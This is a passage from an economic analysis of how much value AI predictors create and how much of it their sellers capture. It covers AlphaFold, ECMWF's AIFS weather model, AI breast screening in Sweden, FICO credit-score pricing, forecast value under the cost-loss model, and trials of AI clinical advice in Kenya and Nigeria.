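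The physics model still gives much finer detail. Its grid points are 9 km apart, compared with 31 km for AIFS, so each AIFS grid cell covers about twelve times the area. ECMWF calls the physics model indispensable for detailed forecasts and for simulating how the atmosphere interacts with the oceans and land. It is also still improving, and upgrades in late 2024 brought its largest gain in skill for more than a decade.

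AIFS needs about 1,000 times less energy to make a forecast than a physics model does, according to ECMWF (2025). Some of this probably comes from AIFS's coarser grid. Halving the grid spacing of a physics model requires roughly eight times as much computation, because the model has four times as many columns of air to simulate and must take time steps half as long. By that rule, going from AIFS's 31 km spacing to 9 km multiplies the computation by (31/9)³, or about 41. If ECMWF's comparison was with its 9 km model, the new method would account for the remaining factor of about 25.

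AIFS is cheap and accurate, but weather services can't yet save that money by switching off the expensive physics model. AIFS starts each forecast from an estimate of the current atmosphere, which ECMWF's physics-based system produces from satellite and other observations. When ECMWF upgraded that system in May 2026, it had to retrain AIFS on data from the new version, as ECMWF's *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* describes.

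Governments paid for AIFS, and ECMWF lets anyone use it. Companies sell forecasts tailored to particular customers, but they rely heavily on such public models and data. A better forecast from AIFS might save an airline or a farmer a lot of money without increasing ECMWF's income.

### A trial of AI in Swedish breast screening

Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 to have regular mammograms (breast X-rays). Two radiologists normally read each one, although radiologists are in short supply. In the MASAI trial, researchers tested whether AI could make much of the second reading unnecessary. They randomly assigned about 106,000 women screened between April 2021 and December 2022 to standard double reading or to reading with AI support.

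The software, a commercial product called Transpara, gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The software also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists still decided which women to call back, but no one reviewed case by case whether the software had assigned a mammogram the right number of readers.

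The AI cut the number of readings by 44%. Double reading takes 2,000 readings for 1,000 women, and a 44% cut leaves 1,120, so about 120 of the 1,000 mammograms got a second reading.

Radiologists with AI support also found 29% more cancers. Some cancers still came to light between screenings. These are called interval cancers and are often more aggressive. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the final results. The table combines them with the detection rates in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel.

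| | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group had 82 interval cancers, 12% fewer than the 93 in the other group. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes this in its headline as "fewer missed cancer cases". The trial does not establish that AI caused the difference, because the numbers are small and the results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Gommers and colleagues had set out to show only that AI support would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and the results met that standard.

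The increase in sensitivity is statistically significant, but about two thirds of it comes from finding more cancers at screening. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. With AI, that is 6.4/(6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. If the interval cancers had stayed at 1.76, sensitivity would still have risen to 78.4%. Some of the extra cancers found might never have harmed the woman, in which case finding them did her no good. The expert panel thinks such harmless cancers are not the main explanation, because most of the extra cancers were small but invasive (able to spread). Longer follow-up would help to settle this.

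It is nevertheless a strong result for an answer-only system. The women had the same examination as before, and radiologists found at least as many dangerous cancers while doing little more than half the reading. The expert panel also cites two non-randomized studies in which detection rose by 17% and 18%. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, said many Swedish regions had already begun using AI in screening, and that starting takes little more than adding the software to existing computer systems.

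Swedish public funds and cancer charities paid for the trial. Sweden's regions run the screening programmes, so the public body that buys the software also benefits from the radiologists' time it saves. In many other countries, one organisation pays and another receives the savings.

### Many authorised devices, few separate payments

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must authorise medical AI of this kind before a company can market it. Its list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The FDA authorised 335 of them in 2025, compared with 42 in the two decades to 2015. About three quarters are for radiology. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) noted in June that the FDA does not seem to have authorised any device that uses generative AI. The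 list therefore consists almost entirely of narrow systems.

Authorisation doesn't guarantee that anyone will pay. Insurers typically pay an American hospital the same fee for carrying out and reading a scan whether or not software helped. Unless the insurer sets a separate payment for the software, the hospital has to recover the software's cost by saving staff time or treating more patients. In mid-2024, Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, had set payments for only about 10 AI devices, according to a trade report quoted by IntuitionLabs. That was about 1% of the roughly 900 entries on the FDA's list at the time.

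In 2020, Medicare agreed to pay hospitals up to an extra $1,040 per patient for using software from Viz.ai, which alerts specialists to suspected strokes on brain scans. Such supplements last only a few years, after which the ordinary fee is supposed to cover the cost. Insurers decide coverage device by device. Headlines in AuntMinnie's *Image Processing* report a coverage decision for the heart-scan company Cleerly that took effect in October 2025, and a Medicare contractor's proposal in January 2026 not to cover AI for brain MRI.

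Insurers have some reason to be cautious. About 97% of the devices reached the market by showing they were substantially equivalent to an existing device, which requires much less evidence than a trial like MASAI provides. Of 691 devices in one review that IntuitionLabs cites, only 1.6% had data from a randomised trial, and fewer than 1% reported patient health outcomes. Low payments could therefore reflect low value in many cases, but identifying those cases would require better trials.

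MASAI's savings would also be smaller in the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading to remove. How much a prediction is worth to a buyer can depend on how the buyer's staff work.

### How much of the benefit does revenue miss?

Breast screening gives the best basis for estimating a predictor's value, because the MASAI trial measured what the predictor changed. In a region that screens 50,000 women a year, double reading would cost $200,000 annually if a radiologist costs $120 an hour and needs a minute for each reading. At MASAI's rates, the predictor would cut that cost by 44%, saving $88,000, or $1.76 per woman, and the region would find 70 more cancers at screening. If finding each of those cancers early is worth $20,000 in better health and cheaper treatment (an invented figure), that adds $1.4 million.

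The region could then afford to pay almost $1.5 million for the software, but it probably wouldn't have to. On the same measure of accuracy, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance, four AI models scored between 0.921 and 0.928 on mammograms from Norway's screening programme. Companies that sell equally good products have to compete on price. At $1 per mammogram, the winner would earn $50,000, about 3% of the benefit. Even if half of the extra cancers would never have caused harm, its revenue would be less than 7% of the benefit.

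A similar calculation is almost useless for estimating AlphaFold's value. Determining 200 million structures in the laboratory at $100,000 per experiment would cost $20 trillion, but nobody would have ordered most of those experiments at any realistic price, and for many proteins a confident prediction is still not as good as an experiment. A better measure would be the amount researchers would pay for access if they had to, which nobody seems to have estimated. The change in what biologists study suggests that this amount is well above zero. If AlphaFold eventually leads to new medicines, drug companies' revenue will include part of its value, even though DeepMind gave the structures away.

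Weather forecasting falls between the two. The improvement in accuracy is well measured, but its value depends on how many people use it to make better decisions. An extra day's notice of heavy rain is valuable to a town only if the town can act on it, for example by closing floodgates.

So revenue understates the value of these predictors, probably by a lot for screening and by an unknown amount for AlphaFold and AIFS. But a seller could not necessarily have collected the difference. The Innovation Growth Lab thinks AlphaFold spread through biology partly because it was free. *AI-qualizing Science* (Divakaruni, Bares and Phalippou, 2025) found that AlphaFold particularly helped researchers at lower-ranked universities, who might have been the first to do without it if DeepMind had charged. Charging for AlphaFold would have produced some revenue but reduced its benefit.

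When many people want the same prediction, it is also hard to keep selling it. DeepMind needs to predict a protein's structure only once, and every biologist can then use the result. An agent that chases late invoices has to do new work for each customer, so each customer has something to pay for. Medical imaging also requires a new prediction for each patient, but hospitals can buy that prediction from several companies, and their own income often doesn't rise when they use it.

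Public funding is one solution, and it has worked for AIFS. But AIFS cost its funders relatively little because ECMWF already had the data, computers and forecasting staff. LawZero would need billions, and it would have to persuade governments to pay before it could show them a trial like MASAI.

### Why a general predictor might do worse

All three kinds of predictor learned from plenty of examples that other people had paid for. At $100,000 each, the 130,000 protein structures would have cost about $13 billion. ERA5 depends on decades of observations by satellites, ships and weather stations. Breast-screening software learned from large numbers of mammograms that radiologists had already read. In each case, the question also had a definite answer that somebody would eventually learn.

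Ampudia Vicente and Richardson conclude that AI of this kind can advance science when the objective is clear, the number of possibilities is huge, and there is ample data or a good simulation. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, similarly expect the returns to AI tools to differ between fields. They contrast biology, which is rich in data, with physics, where observations that challenge current theory are rare. Customers would ask a general predictor many questions that meet none of these conditions. A company deciding whether to enter a new market has only a few comparable cases to learn from, and may never find out what would have happened if it had decided differently.

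The narrow predictors have weaknesses even in their own fields. AlphaFold assigns much lower confidence to some proteins than others, and a static structure does not show how a protein moves as it works. AIFS underestimates the strongest storms. A newer version of Transpara gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists found at screening, up from 87.1% for the older version. But it gave that score to only about 45% of interval cancers, which radiologists had missed, the same share as before. Better predictions would help most with these missed cancers. Users would probably give a general predictor many more such cases, because they would turn to it when existing methods had failed.

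Scientist AI might also have strengths that narrow predictors lack. AlphaFold can't suggest which disease to study or explain why a drug failed, whereas Scientist AI is supposed to propose theories and estimate how likely each one is. Commercial language models have already shown that one system can learn usefully about many subjects, so the record of narrow predictors could understate what a general one would achieve. That record offers very little evidence either way about questions with few precedents.

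Each of the narrow predictors also fit into work that people were already doing. Biologists used known structures as starting points, weather services distributed forecasts from computer models, and radiologists decided which women to call back. These users knew what to do with the predictions, though even trained users can ignore a good prediction or trust a bad one. A business owner who learns that a customer has a 59% chance of paying within two weeks has no established routine for using that information. The seller of a general predictor would have to help customers find decisions that its answers could improve, and that help might account for much of the cost of selling it.

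## What do buyers pay for a good probability forecast?

A forecast is worth money to a buyer only if it could change what the buyer does. Meteorologists calculate its value with a simple method called the cost-loss model. The price a seller can charge may differ from that value, and American credit scores show how much it depends on rules and competition.

### The cost-loss model

Suppose a fruit grower can heat an orchard on cold nights. Heating costs C whether or not frost comes. If frost comes and the heaters are off, the grower loses L. When the probability of frost is p, leaving the heaters off costs pL on average, so the grower should heat when pL > C, or p > C/L. In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson take a case where protection costs a tenth of the loss. At that ratio, the grower should heat whenever the chance of frost is above 10%.

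Say heating costs $10 a night, an unprotected frost costs $100, and frost comes on 5% of nights. Without a forecast, the grower's cheaper option is never to heat, which loses an average of $5 a night, compared with spending $10 to heat every night.

Suppose a well-calibrated forecast gives a 40% chance of frost on one night in ten and a 1.1% chance on the others, so frost comes about as often as those chances imply. The grower heats only on the 40% nights, which costs an average of $1 a night (0.1 × $10). Frost on the other nights costs about another $1 (0.9 × 0.011 × $100). The average nightly expense falls from $5 to $2, so the forecast is worth $3 a night. This is its value of information, meaning how much it improves the decision's outcome on average.

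With a perfect forecast, the grower would heat only on the 5% of nights when frost comes. The expense would be the base rate multiplied by C, according to a guide from CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre. Here that is 0.05 × $10, or $0.50, so a perfect forecast is worth $4.50. The imperfect forecast is worth two thirds of that, even though most of its warnings are false alarms.

The same forecast can be worth much less to someone with a different heating cost. In the table, only that cost changes; the loss is still $100 and the base rate is still 5%.

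| Cost of heating | Expense without a forecast | Expense with the forecast | Value of the forecast | Value of a perfect forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | $1 | $0 | $0.95 |
| $5 | $5 | $1.50 | $3.50 | $4.75 |
| $10 | $5 | $2 | $3 | $4.50 |
| $30 | $5 | $4 | $1 | $3.50 |
| $50 | $5 | $5 | $0 | $2.50 |

A grower who can heat for $1 should do it every night, because even a 1.1% chance of losing $100 is an expected loss of $1.10. A grower who would have to spend $50 should never heat, because a 40% chance of losing $100 is an expected loss of only $40. The forecast wouldn't change either grower's decision, so neither should pay for it. CAWCR notes that a forecast's value, as a share of what a perfect forecast would be worth, is greatest when C/L equals the base rate. In the table, this is the case for the grower whose heating costs $5, who has no reason to prefer either choice before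 seeing the forecast.

A grower with no heaters loses $5 a night with or without a forecast, so even a perfect forecast is worth nothing to them. More generally, forecasts have value only if decision makers can change their behaviour, according to a chapter on weather and the economy published by Tudor Rose.

The model is very simple, and Richardson says in *Predictability and economic value* that it has obvious limitations. For example, real protection seldom prevents the whole loss. If the heaters save only half the crop, each 40% night costs $10 for heating and an average of $20 in damage. The total expense then averages $4 a night, and the forecast is worth $1 instead of $3. The model also ignores risk. A grower who would go bankrupt after two bad frosts might sensibly pay more than the average saving.

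A badly calibrated forecast can be worse than none. If it gives a 12% chance of frost on the ordinary nights, when the true chance is 1.1%, a grower who believes it will heat every night and spend $10, twice the expense of having no forecast. A customer who has kept records can avoid this by noticing how rarely frost follows a 12% forecast, but a new customer has no records to check.

A forecast is also worth more to someone who makes the decision often. It is worth $3 to someone who faces the $10 decision once and $270 to someone who faces it on 90 nights a year. The best customers for a predictor therefore make the same costly decision many times, can act on the answer, and are often close to undecided without it.

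### Selling weather forecasts when good ones are free

Public weather services, including ECMWF, already give away very good forecasts, so a private company can charge only for what it adds. If the $3 forecast in the example is free, a perfect private forecast is worth at most another $1.50 a night to the grower. One that closes a third of that gap adds 50 cents a night, or $45 over a season of 90 nights. A grower with a hundred times as much at stake would gain $4,500, which might cover the cost of a salesperson's visit.

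A weather company has good reason to look for large customers, such as airlines and electricity suppliers, and to sell them something the free public service doesn't offer. It might forecast ice on a particular runway, or have a meteorologist telephone the airport when the risk passes an agreed level. Customers may pay well for this, but they are partly paying for help with the decision. A company that sold only the probability would find it harder to compete with the free service.

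The free forecasts are probably worth far more to the public than these companies earn, but large estimates of that value deserve some caution. A forecast is worth only what people save by acting on it, such as the cars they move and the lives they protect, but it's easy to count all the damage the weather does instead. According to the chapter from Tudor Rose, the relationship between weather damage and the value of forecasts is "neither direct nor clear". A storm that destroys $100 million of buildings does most of that damage even if everyone knows it is coming.

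### What lenders pay for credit scores

Credit scores are a better example of what a prediction can earn. A credit score is a three-digit number that a company calculates from a person's record of debts and payments, and a higher score means a lower risk of default. A lender can convert a score into a probability of default by checking how often past borrowers with the same score failed to repay.

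The best-known scores come from Fair Isaac Corporation, usually called FICO. FICO's *Form 8-K* (2026) reports $1.238 billion in revenue from scores for the nine months to June 2026, and Zacks Equity Research's *FICO Q4 Earnings Beat on Scores, Pricing and Software Growth* gives $414 million for the next three months. Revenue from scores for the company's financial year was therefore $1.65 billion, up from $1.17 billion the year before. The earlier total includes the $312 million that FICO reported for that year's last quarter.

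FICO also sells software that lenders use to analyse data and make decisions automatically. That business brought in about $880 million over the same year. Scores brought in almost twice as much, so FICO earns more from predictions than from the means of acting on them. The predictions are also very profitable. FICO as a whole spent about $210 million on research and development that year and kept half of its revenue as operating profit.

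Most of the recent growth came from higher prices for mortgage scores. Zacks Equity Research reports that FICO's revenue from new mortgages between July and September was 72% higher than a year earlier, although volumes had fallen by a high single-digit percentage. Revenue per mortgage score must therefore have risen by 85% to 90%. New mortgages accounted for 58% of all score revenue in those months, or about $240 million.

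In the spring of 2026, FICO's traditional score, Classic FICO, cost $10 each time a lender requested it. Alternatively, the lender could pay $4.95 per score and another $33 per score for each borrower whose loan closed. A lender that used only FICO's newer score, 10T, could pay $0.99 and then $65 if the loan closed. These are the wholesale prices that resellers pay before they add credit reports and their own charges.

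A lender that buys 100 Classic FICO scores pays $1,000 on the flat plan. On the other plan, it pays $495 + 10 × $33 = $825 if ten of the scores are for loans that go ahead, and $1,485 if thirty are. The plans cost the same when about 15% of the scores are for loans that go ahead, ignoring the charges for reissuing a score, which the second plan also covered.

FICO justified the extra fee by pointing out that mortgage insurers, investors and rating agencies use the score after the lender has finished with it. A score, like an AlphaFold protein structure, can serve many users once it exists. FICO could collect some of the value of that later use by charging lenders more for completed loans.

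The fee was unpopular, and FICO may drop it. Sexton (2026) reports in *Credit score cost battle intensifies as lenders ask FICO for more time* that FICO said in December that its 2027 pricing "does not include a funded-loan fee". The week before, The Mortgage Collaborative, a network of independent lenders, had asked FICO to explain how it would charge for completed loans and to postpone the new prices from January to at least April. Many of the network's members still didn't know what a credit file would cost them. FICO replied that resellers decide the final price.

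### How much of the price comes from the prediction?

A lender could easily gain more than $10 from a good score. Suppose it earns $5,000 on a loan that is repaid and loses $50,000 on a default, and 5% of applicants would default. Without a score, it does best to lend to everybody. Now suppose a score identifies the tenth of applicants who have a 40% chance of default. Refusing one of them avoids an average default loss of $20,000 and gives up an average of $3,000 in earnings, a net gain of $17,000. Because the lender refuses one applicant in ten, the score is worth $1,700 per applicant. These figures are invented, but the $1,700 would have to be more than a hundred times too high for a $10 score to be a bad purchase.

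But this doesn't explain FICO's price, because a lender compares the score with the next best one. The main competitor is VantageScore, which belongs to the three credit bureaus, Experian, Equifax and TransUnion. Both companies' scores are calculated from the bureaus' records of debts and payments. At the beginning of 2026, TransUnion charged lenders $4 for VantageScore 4.0. In March, it cut the price to 99 cents and kept the score free for mortgage customers who also bought a FICO score (TransUnion, 2026). Nunes (2026) reports that Equifax will keep its price at $1 through 2027.

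| Score | Price each time | Extra charge if the loan goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Classic FICO, flat plan | $10 | none |
| Classic FICO, alternative plan | $4.95 | $33 |
| FICO 10T only | $0.99 | $65 |
| VantageScore 4.0 from TransUnion, January 2026 | $4 | none listed |
| VantageScore 4.0 from TransUnion, March 2026 | $0.99 | none listed |
| VantageScore 4.0 from Equifax, through 2027 | $1 | none listed |

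The bureaus can afford to charge so little because they also sell the credit reports. Brokers said in January that a combined report from all three bureaus could cost more than $200 (Bolivar, 2026, *Pulte targets FICO ‘monopolies’ while lenders shift to VantageScore*). For a single borrower, three FICO scores at $10 each would account for only $30 of that. A company that controls the data can give the prediction away and still be paid for the data, but FICO depends on the bureaus for its data.

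A rule made lenders buy FICO's score. Most American lenders sell their ordinary mortgages to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that the government backs and regulates. Both add a charge to each loan that depends on the borrower's credit score and the size of the down payment. Protos' *Bill Pulte’s tweet cost FICO shareholders $4 billion* explains that until 2026 their tables for this charge worked only with Classic FICO, so a lender needed that score for every such loan. The lender would have had to buy it even if another score had been more accurate and free.

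FICO raised its prices sharply under this arrangement. Bill Pulte, who heads the federal agency that regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, puts the increase at 1,800% since 2020, while TransUnion puts it at more than 1,600% over four years. Neither is neutral, since Pulte was campaigning against FICO and TransUnion sells the rival score. But FICO's own accounts show that its recent growth has come from higher prices, not higher volumes.

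### Competition arrives

A trial with 50 lenders began in May 2026, and in September Pulte opened VantageScore to every lender that sells loans to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. At that point, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac still deducted 20 points from a VantageScore. At the end of the month, Pulte announced that both scores would use the same table, with no deduction, for loans from October 1.

FICO's shares fell 27% the next day and were heading for their worst day since May 1989, according to Reuters' *Le cours de l'action Fair Isaac s'effondre*. Protos calculated that they were down 75% from their November 2024 peak. FICO's scores were as accurate as they had been a week earlier, so investors evidently thought much of the company's value came from the requirement to buy them.

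Lenders moved quickly too. Fannie Mae told the press that 37% of the conventional applications created in its underwriting system in September included a VantageScore. Some loans carry both scores, so this doesn't mean 37% of lenders had stopped buying from FICO. The lender Pennymac, for instance, requires both on the loans it buys from other lenders when they use VantageScore. Informative Research (2026), which supplies credit reports to lenders, notes that Classic FICO is also still required when a person rather than a computer assesses the application.

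In response, FICO will hold its wholesale price at $10 in 2027 for lenders in its "Preferred Program" and include the newer 10T score at no extra charge. It is also negotiating individual prices with customers. Its chief executive, Will Lansing, would not tell analysts whether the average price would rise or fall, and said FICO would publish less about its prices, according to Zacks Equity Research's *FICO Q4'26 Earnings Call Highlights Pricing Uncertainty for FY27*. The effect of competition on FICO's revenue won't be visible for some time, because its last reported quarter ended the day before the new rule took effect.

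Now that lenders can choose between credit scores, they may have a stronger reason to choose the higher score than the more accurate one. An executive at United Wholesale Mortgage described borrowers with a FICO score of 642 and a VantageScore of 708. If the same pricing table applies to both scores, the higher number can mean a lower charge. Rocket Mortgage, which has made VantageScore its preferred score for eligible loans to its own customers, says that those who saved money with it saved an average of $1,600 at closing. The difference between a $1 score and a $10 score is small by comparison.

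Lenders may choose between the scores for each loan, provided they use the same one for every borrower on it. A lender that sells its loans also passes on most of the default risk, so it gains little from a more accurate prediction. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac take on that risk, but the lender picks the score. If lenders always pick the more favorable score, borrowers with a score of 700 will become riskier on average, even if both companies' formulas are sound. Buyers can therefore strongly want a prediction without wanting accuracy, which would be a problem for a company whose main advantage was honest probabilities.

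### Why buyers find it hard to judge a forecaster

Even a lender that cared only about accuracy would have trouble comparing the two scores. TransUnion advertises the "unmatched predictive power" of VantageScore combined with its data. FICO cites a study by its own scientists, who found that Classic FICO probably predicts better once they adjust for what they call a statistical anomaly. FICO adds that its score was in use during the 2008 financial crisis and that its competitor's performance in a crisis is unknown. Both companies are promoting their own products, and a lender can't quickly test their claims because a mortgage can take years to default.

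A large lender can at least test the scores on its old loans, and TransUnion offers historical data for this for free. The test is much more reliable with many past cases. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 20 separate events a 30% chance. If the forecasts are right, about six events will happen, but the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7/20), or about 10 percentage points, so nine events (45%) would not be very surprising. With 1,000 events, the standard error is 1.4 points, and a result of 45% would show that the forecaster was badly wrong. Lenders have thousands of comparable loans, while a company that buys a forecast about entering one new country has a single case.

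The problem is worst for rare disasters, and insurers routinely buy predictions of these. Verisk and Moody's RMS sell catastrophe models, which simulate many thousands of possible years of hurricanes, earthquakes or floods and estimate the damage to the buildings an insurer covers. The models produce probabilities, such as a 0.5% chance that claims exceed $1 billion in a year. The insurer uses these to set premiums and decide how much reinsurance (insurance for insurers) to buy.

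If the true chance of such a year is 1%, twice what the model gives, the chance of no disaster in 20 years is 0.99²⁰, or 82%. If the model is right, that chance is 0.995²⁰, or 90%. So 20 years without a disaster would hardly help anyone tell which estimate is right, although the insurer might be holding far too little money if the true chance is 1%. Buyers have to judge the model by its physics, its record on smaller events and its maker's reputation.

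This uncertainty makes it hard for a new company to enter the market, but it can help an established one. An insurer and its reinsurer need a common basis for agreeing on a price, and a model they both already know is convenient even if a newer one might be better. Investors who buy part of the risk also want familiar numbers. FICO makes a similar argument for its own score. It says that rating agencies and lenders built their capital requirements around Classic FICO, so firms that hold mortgages scored by its competitor will probably need to hold more capital. If that is true, switching would cost lenders money regardless of which score predicts better.

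Verisk and Moody's sell much more than catastrophe models, so their total revenue is a poor measure of what insurers pay for the probabilities. But insurers meet the other conditions for valuable forecasts. They make similar decisions about thousands of buildings, have a lot of money at stake, and can act on a forecast by changing a premium or declining a policy.

### Prediction markets and trading

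Kalshi and Polymarket publish probabilities about elections, interest rates, sports and much else, which anyone can see for free. The probabilities come from the prices of contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If traders are paying 62 cents, they collectively put the chance at roughly 62%. The exchanges make their money mainly from people who trade these contracts.

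An exchange that charges a fee per contract has a reason to choose questions people like betting on, which are often not the ones where a forecast would be useful. At one cent per contract, a football match with ten million contracts traded earns the exchange $100,000. A market on whether a new bridge will open late might save a haulage company millions, but if people trade only 5,000 contracts, the exchange earns $50. The company could pay the exchange to run the market, or pay traders to take part, but its competitors would also see the price unless the exchange kept it private.

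In finance, the owner of a very good forecast might also choose not to sell it. Suppose a contract trades at 50 cents and a forecaster knows that the true probability is 55%. Each contract is worth 5 cents more than it costs, so the forecaster can buy 100,000 and expect to make $5,000, as long as the purchases don't push the price up. If the forecaster sells the forecast to every trader instead, they all buy, the price rises to 55 cents and the forecast becomes worthless to them. A trading forecast loses value as more traders act on it, whereas a frost forecast is just as useful to a grower when other growers have it too.

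The best way to profit from a good probability forecast is to trade on it, which goes beyond answering questions. A company that doesn't let its AI system act could have employees place the trades, but it would lose to faster traders when fractions of a second matter. It could also sell the forecast to one fund for a high price. Either way, much of the gain would go to whoever takes the position and bears the risk.

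### What could an AI forecaster charge?

Researchers compare AI forecasters with people by giving both the same questions before anybody knows the answers. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave 80% to an event that happened scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, while one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. In comparisons from around 2024, experienced human forecasters generally did better than the best language models. Models have since improved so much that those results are a poor guide to how the two compare now.

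A better Brier score doesn't always make a forecast more valuable. Suppose one forecast gives a 1.1% chance of frost on every ordinary night, and an AI forecaster can divide those nights into some with a 0.5% chance and others with a 2% chance. The AI forecaster would have the better Brier score. But the grower with $10 heating heats only when the chance is above 10%, so the improvement is worth nothing to that grower. A grower with $1 heating would benefit, because they could now leave the heaters off on the 0.5% nights. A seller would need to know what decisions its customers use the forecast for to know which improvements they would pay for.

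Specialist forecasters also have to compete with chatbots that buyers already have. Anyone with a chatbot subscription can ask it for a probability at no extra charge, so a specialist can charge only for being better than the chatbot. Customers with a few unrelated questions a year will struggle to tell whether the specialist is better.

A forecast is also inexpensive to produce once the model exists. At the prices used in the earlier comparison of questions and agent tasks, $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, an AI system could read 50,000 tokens of news and write 5,000 tokens of reasoning for 37.5 cents. If several companies had equally good models, competition would push the price towards that amount. Lenders already pay only about a dollar for a VantageScore when deciding whether to make one of the largest loans in a household's life.

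For many everyday business decisions, a forecast isn't worth even that much. The owner with the $4,000 invoice had a 35% chance of being paid within two weeks without a phone call and a 60% chance with one. If money costs the business 10% a year, getting $4,000 two weeks sooner is worth about $15. If the call takes $10 of the owner's time and changes the outcome only a quarter of the time, it gains less than $4 on average and isn't worth making. A perfect forecast would identify the quarter of cases where the call changes the outcome, and the owner would gain $5 in each. That makes the forecast worth a little over $1 per invoice, minus the value of the time the owner spends reading it.

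At $10 a forecast, a company with a general predictor would have to sell 1.3 billion forecasts a year to cover the roughly $13 billion Anthropic spends on developing and testing models. At $1, it would have to sell 13 billion. If FICO received $10 for each mortgage score, its $240 million in the summer quarter came from about 24 million scores, or 96 million a year at that pace. Even at $10 a forecast, the company would have to sell more than thirteen times as many.

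A developer could earn more by charging a few customers much higher prices. A drug company deciding whether to spend $500 million on a trial could pay $1 million for a forecast that improved its decision even slightly, if it had good reason to trust the forecaster. The developer might also get access to private data that competitors lack, such as the records of many insurers or manufacturers. But the owners of that data would want a share of the revenue, or might train a predictor themselves.

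A predictor could also gain official status, which may suit LawZero's guardrail better than a general forecaster. An insurer could refuse to cover a company's AI agents unless an approved predictor checked each risky action, or a regulator could require the check by law. Agents act constantly, so whether to allow their actions would be a large, repeated decision. Buyers would pay because they had to, as mortgage lenders did for Classic FICO. But an insurer or regulator would first want evidence that the predictor's probabilities were right for serious harms. These harms are rare, so checking the probabilities would be about as hard as checking a model of the worst hurricanes.

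## How much value is lost when people must carry out the advice?

When an AI system only answers questions, its users have to do the rest of the job, which limits how much time good answers can save. In trials of AI advice, people also left much of the advice unused or used the wrong parts of it.

### How much time can answers save?

Amdahl's law, the formula behind Branwen's argument about slow steps, limits how much AI can speed up a whole job. If AI makes a fraction a of the job k times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of 1/((1 − a) + a/k), which cannot exceed 1/(1 − a) however large k is.

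| Share of the job that AI speeds up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.82 | 5.26 | 10 |

Suppose a business owner spends ten hours a month on late payments. Three of those hours go to deciding whom to chase and what to write, and seven go to looking up amounts, sending messages, phoning customers and updating the accounts. Instant answers would reduce the total to seven hours, making the job about 1.4 times faster, however good the answers were. If reading the answers took half an hour, the total would be seven and a half hours and the job only 1.33 times faster. An agent that provided the same instant answers and also did the other work in half the time would reduce the total to three and a half hours.

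The formula assumes that people do the same work as before, to the same standard, so it leaves out the value of better decisions. A doctor who chooses a better drug in the same ten minutes saves no time, but the patient benefits. A chemist who drops a hopeless compound can spend the next year on a promising one.

Advice can also remove work. In the earlier example, a phone call changed the outcome for only a quarter of late invoices. If the owner spends four of the seven hours on calls, and a predictor identifies the quarter of calls worth making, they take one hour. With instant answers, the whole job then takes four hours instead of ten. That is 2.5 times as fast, above the supposed limit of 1.4. The AI in Swedish breast screening saved work this way, by making 44% of the readings unnecessary.

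So the formula can understate what answers are worth. It can also overstate it, because it assumes that people use every answer well.

### Better records, but not clearly healthier patients

Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi where most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a year's internship. Its AI Consult software uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the patient's record for mistakes as the officer fills it in. A green tick means it found none, and a yellow bell marks advice that the officer can open or ignore. The officer must acknowledge a red warning before going on, but doesn't have to change anything.

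*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared almost 40,000 visits from early 2025. Penda had randomly given the software to half the officers in each clinic. Physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the software. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group, with about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

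Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested an almost identical tool in a second trial, which ran from April to July 2025 and enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 officers (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and between officers, the researchers estimate that the AI prevented five failures per 1,000 patients, but their data are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures to one more. As in the first trial, experts who read a sample of the records rated the AI group's diagnoses and treatment plans as more appropriate.

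Treatment rarely fails at these clinics, so a small benefit would be hard to detect. Alternatively, the advice may improve officers' records more than their care, and a reviewer who sees only the records can't easily tell the difference.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) studied 660 patients at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A community health worker examined each patient, wrote a care plan, read a language model's comments and revised the plan. A physician then examined and treated the same patient. For 491 of the patients, the physician later graded both versions of the worker's plan, presented in random order, without knowing which was which.

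The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and in 95% of visits they said the model had helped them provide better care. But physicians found errors in 64% of the original plans, and the revisions lowered that share by only about one percentage point, which could be due to chance.

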